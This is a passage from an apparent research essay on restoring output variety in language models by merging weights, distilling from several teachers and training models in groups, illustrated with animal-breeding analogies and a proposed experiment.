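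Merging with an ancestor worked much better than merging with a contemporary, but accuracy was still 14 points lower than with no merging at all. In this design, crossing also had little chance of improving the final result, because every lineage would learn all six skills anyway. Merging could help more when a partner has something the other lineage will never learn alone.

### Conflict and disagreement

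Gilestro also tested what makes two models incompatible. Some pairs of image classifiers learned contradictory labels for some of the same images. As the share of contradictory classes rose, the merged network's accuracy fell from 97% to 3%. Other pairs learned different classes without contradictions, for up to 6.4 times as long as the original training. Each of these networks scored about 50% alone, but averaging the two produced a network that scored 95.5%.

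Language models gave similar results. Some pairs learned opposite conventions for ambiguous instructions, such as whether to sort a list in ascending or descending order. When their training conflicted completely, the merged models scored between 0.02 and 0.16 on those instructions, while each parent scored 0.23 to 0.25 under its own convention. Models specialised in unrelated tasks merged better after longer training, and accuracy rose from 0.76 after one pass through the data to 0.95 after twelve. Contradictory conventions therefore seem to matter more than how long the models trained separately.

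But conflict between skills does not explain when the six-generation population collapsed. Two of its skills required different answer formats for similar questions, "yes" or "no" for one and "1" or "2" for the other. Gilestro moved these skills to the first two generations in one version and the last two in another, and the timing of the main collapse hardly changed. In the second version, it began before the conflicting skills were introduced. The remaining possible explanations are the age of the adapters and the number of skills each one held, which always increased together.

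Developers can look for conflict before merging two models by asking both the same questions. In 39 pairs of specialists, the share of questions on which the parents disagreed had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the accuracy lost in the merge (1 would be a perfect match in ranking). The distance between the models' weights had no detectable link to the loss. How closely the two sets of weight changes pointed in the same direction correlated with it at 0.60 at first, but this fell to 0.03 after Gilestro added pairs that had trained on the same prompts without conflict. The sample was too small to show that disagreement was a reliably better predictor than the alternatives.

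This result is a problem for anyone who wants to use merging to add variety. Conservationists look for partners with low kinship, and a developer would similarly want a partner model that gives different answers, but disagreement predicted a worse merge. However, Gilestro scored answers as right or wrong under a fixed convention, so a merged model that mixed two conventions made errors. If one parent compares time to a river and the other compares it to a weaver, the developer wants a merged model that sometimes does each. The experiments do not show whether merging would give that mixture, only one of the metaphors, or a muddle of both.

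### Crossing a model with its own base

Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) measured variety after a merge in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*. They built models that took their lower layers, nearest the input, from an assistant and their upper layers from its base model. They tried every split point in 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, generating ten outputs for each of 500 inputs in translation, summarisation, stories and dialogue.

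The merged models' outputs differed more in meaning than the assistant's at almost every split. In most comparisons on translation and summarisation, the merged models offered a better trade-off between diversity and quality than raising the temperature. Users need variety least on these two tasks, and the researchers did not measure the quality of the stories or dialogue. They also prompted the assistants in plain text, without the chat format used in their training. This probably explains why the Qwen assistant did worse than its base model, and makes the comparison with assistants less reliable.

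Averaging checkpoints from the same training run can also help. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), averaging an early and a late SFT checkpoint improved accuracy on mathematics problems, both with one try and with several. The gain with several tries suggests that averaging recovered useful variation.

Both methods resemble breeding an animal with a stored ancestor, because they can recover variety that the line once had but cannot add any from another line. Sumita and colleagues also warn that their merged models may have lost some of the assistant's safety behaviour.

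### Crossing through training data

Models can also inherit from several parents through distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate teacher models. The student and teachers do not need to have the same structure. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), Llama models fine-tuned on text from several models predicted human writing better than those fine-tuned on text from one, and their output narrowed less. This is consistent with the recovery in Olmo 3's Instruct lineage after SFT on broader data.

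Training a student on several teachers does not guarantee varied answers, however, because imitation can reduce variety. *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) studies a method where the student writes its own answers and the teacher's probabilities guide its corrections. On competition mathematics, students got better at solving problems on the first try, but they remained well behind the teacher when both had 16 tries. Some modified versions of the method recovered much of the difference. Other developers combine data and weights. In *Latent-MOPD* (2026), specialist teachers take turns training one student, which can start from an average of the teachers' weights. The paper's benchmarks measure how much of each teacher's skill the student acquires, but they don't measure how varied the student's answers are.

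Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, kept models separate during training but let them exchange answers. They started with copies of one model and gave some the role of writing solutions and others the role of criticising them:

1. Three solvers each answer a problem.
2. Three critics read a summary of the other agents' answers and write revised ones.
3. A majority vote among the critics decides which answer to treat as correct.
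4. Each solver trains only on its own answers that match the vote. Each critic trains only on its own debates that ended with the winning answer, including some that began with a wrong one.

Over five rounds, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 58.8% to 66.0% for the system based on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, and from 22.5% to 28.2% for the one based on Mistral 7B. When the researchers instead trained a single model on all the winning answers, accuracy stopped improving after one round and then fell. The single model's answers also became much more alike, as measured by embedding distance, while the group's answers stayed about as varied as before.

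This is reasonable evidence that separate training preserves useful differences for a few rounds. But the researchers measured differences between agents, so each agent could still have become narrower. The majority vote also discards correct minority answers. In a simulation by Gilestro, a population whose members were selected for agreement, with no outside check, converged with high confidence on a poor solution. Running several models is expensive, and Subramaniam and colleagues left the combination with RLHF or DPO to future work.

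Larger groups of models may help for longer. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After training, each copy wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided equally among the copies. They repeated the process for ten rounds and judged each group by how well its models predicted real Wikipedia text.

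A single model did best for the first two or three rounds, because it had all the data. Over ten rounds, four models did best on average, and sixteen did best when the models had 350 million weights instead of 125 million. Adding 10% real text in every round reduced the differences between groups, but the best number of models still rose with the number of rounds.

Hodel and West suggest that a model gains more from text that differs from its own output. Their design also gave each model less data as the group grew, which may have limited the damage from training on poor text. They report that data size alone could not explain the results, and that two models from different families did better than two from the same family. However, the test measures how well the models predict real text, and a group could do well on it even if each model gave the same answer every time a user asked for a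 joke.

### Variety within lines and between them

Crossing makes each line more varied but makes the lines more alike. Suppose one model always gives idea A and another always gives idea B. If both replace the same share of their answers with the other's, each model will give both ideas, but the two models will differ less from each other.

| Share exchanged | Two answers from one model differ | Answers from the two models differ | Two answers from the combined pool differ |
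|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 82% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The exchange benefits someone who uses only one of these models, but it does not change the total variety, so someone who already consults both gains nothing.

Mixing models can also reduce the total number of ideas they hold between them. Suppose two models each hold a different idea. If they never mix, drift cannot remove either idea, because each model has only one. If they mix completely and then train separately on their own output until each has one idea left, there is a 50% chance that both end up with the same one. *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (2024) reports a related limit, that gains from repeated merging stall as the models grow alike, and proposes using their kinship to choose which models to merge and when to stop.

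Keeping model lines separate does not protect variety against selection, because lines trained on the same reward tend to lose the same ideas. Developers who want lines to stay different therefore need to give them different data, raters or goals, as well as limit exchange between them.

One-way crossing is a useful compromise. Bringing Texas pumas to Florida changed the Florida population but not the Texas one. Developers could add some of the second model's answers to the first model's training and keep the second model unchanged as a future donor. In the example, a one-way exchange of 10% would give the first model the same 18% as a two-way exchange, and the second model would still give only B.

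### A test of open-ended variety

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion weights or fewer and measured accuracy on tasks with known answers. Sumita and colleagues measured variety in stories, but they crossed an assistant with its own base model, not with another line. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) notes that an earlier study of averaging pretrained and RLHF models did not examine output diversity. Researchers therefore still need to test directly whether crossing separate lines restores variety in open-ended answers after preference training.

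Researchers could start with one base model and train four assistants from it, using preferences from different groups of raters. They would then make several kinds of cross between pairs of assistants:

- a plain average of the weights, and a conflict-aware merge
- a student trained on equal numbers of answers from both parents
- a one-way cross, in which one parent learns from a small share of the other's answers
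- a merge of each assistant with the base model, to compare a new partner with an ancestor.

The test would also need controls. Averaging two models trained separately with the same raters would show what averaging does when the lines hardly differ, and giving an uncrossed assistant the same amount of extra training would show what training does alone. The most demanding comparison would be with the two intact parents, with one chosen at random to answer each request. If the crossed model gave less variety than this pair at the same quality, its only advantage would be that one model is cheaper to run than two.

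For each of several hundred open-ended requests, the researchers would sample perhaps 50 answers from each model at a fixed temperature, sort the valid ones by idea, and calculate the effective number of ideas for each model and for the group of models as a whole. They would check whether each idea in a crossed model's answers came from one parent, both or neither, because an idea from neither could be an invention or nonsense. People who didn't know which model wrote each answer would rate quality and check a sample of the sorting.

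The researchers should then give every model several more rounds of preference training, since an early gain can disappear, as it did in the wolves and foxes. Half of the models would keep the original reward, and half would use one, such as MARA, that protects good but rare answers. If the imported ideas disappeared only under the original reward, selection would be the problem, and more frequent crossing would not solve it. If they disappeared under both, the researchers could repeat the training with more samples per prompt to test whether drift was responsible.
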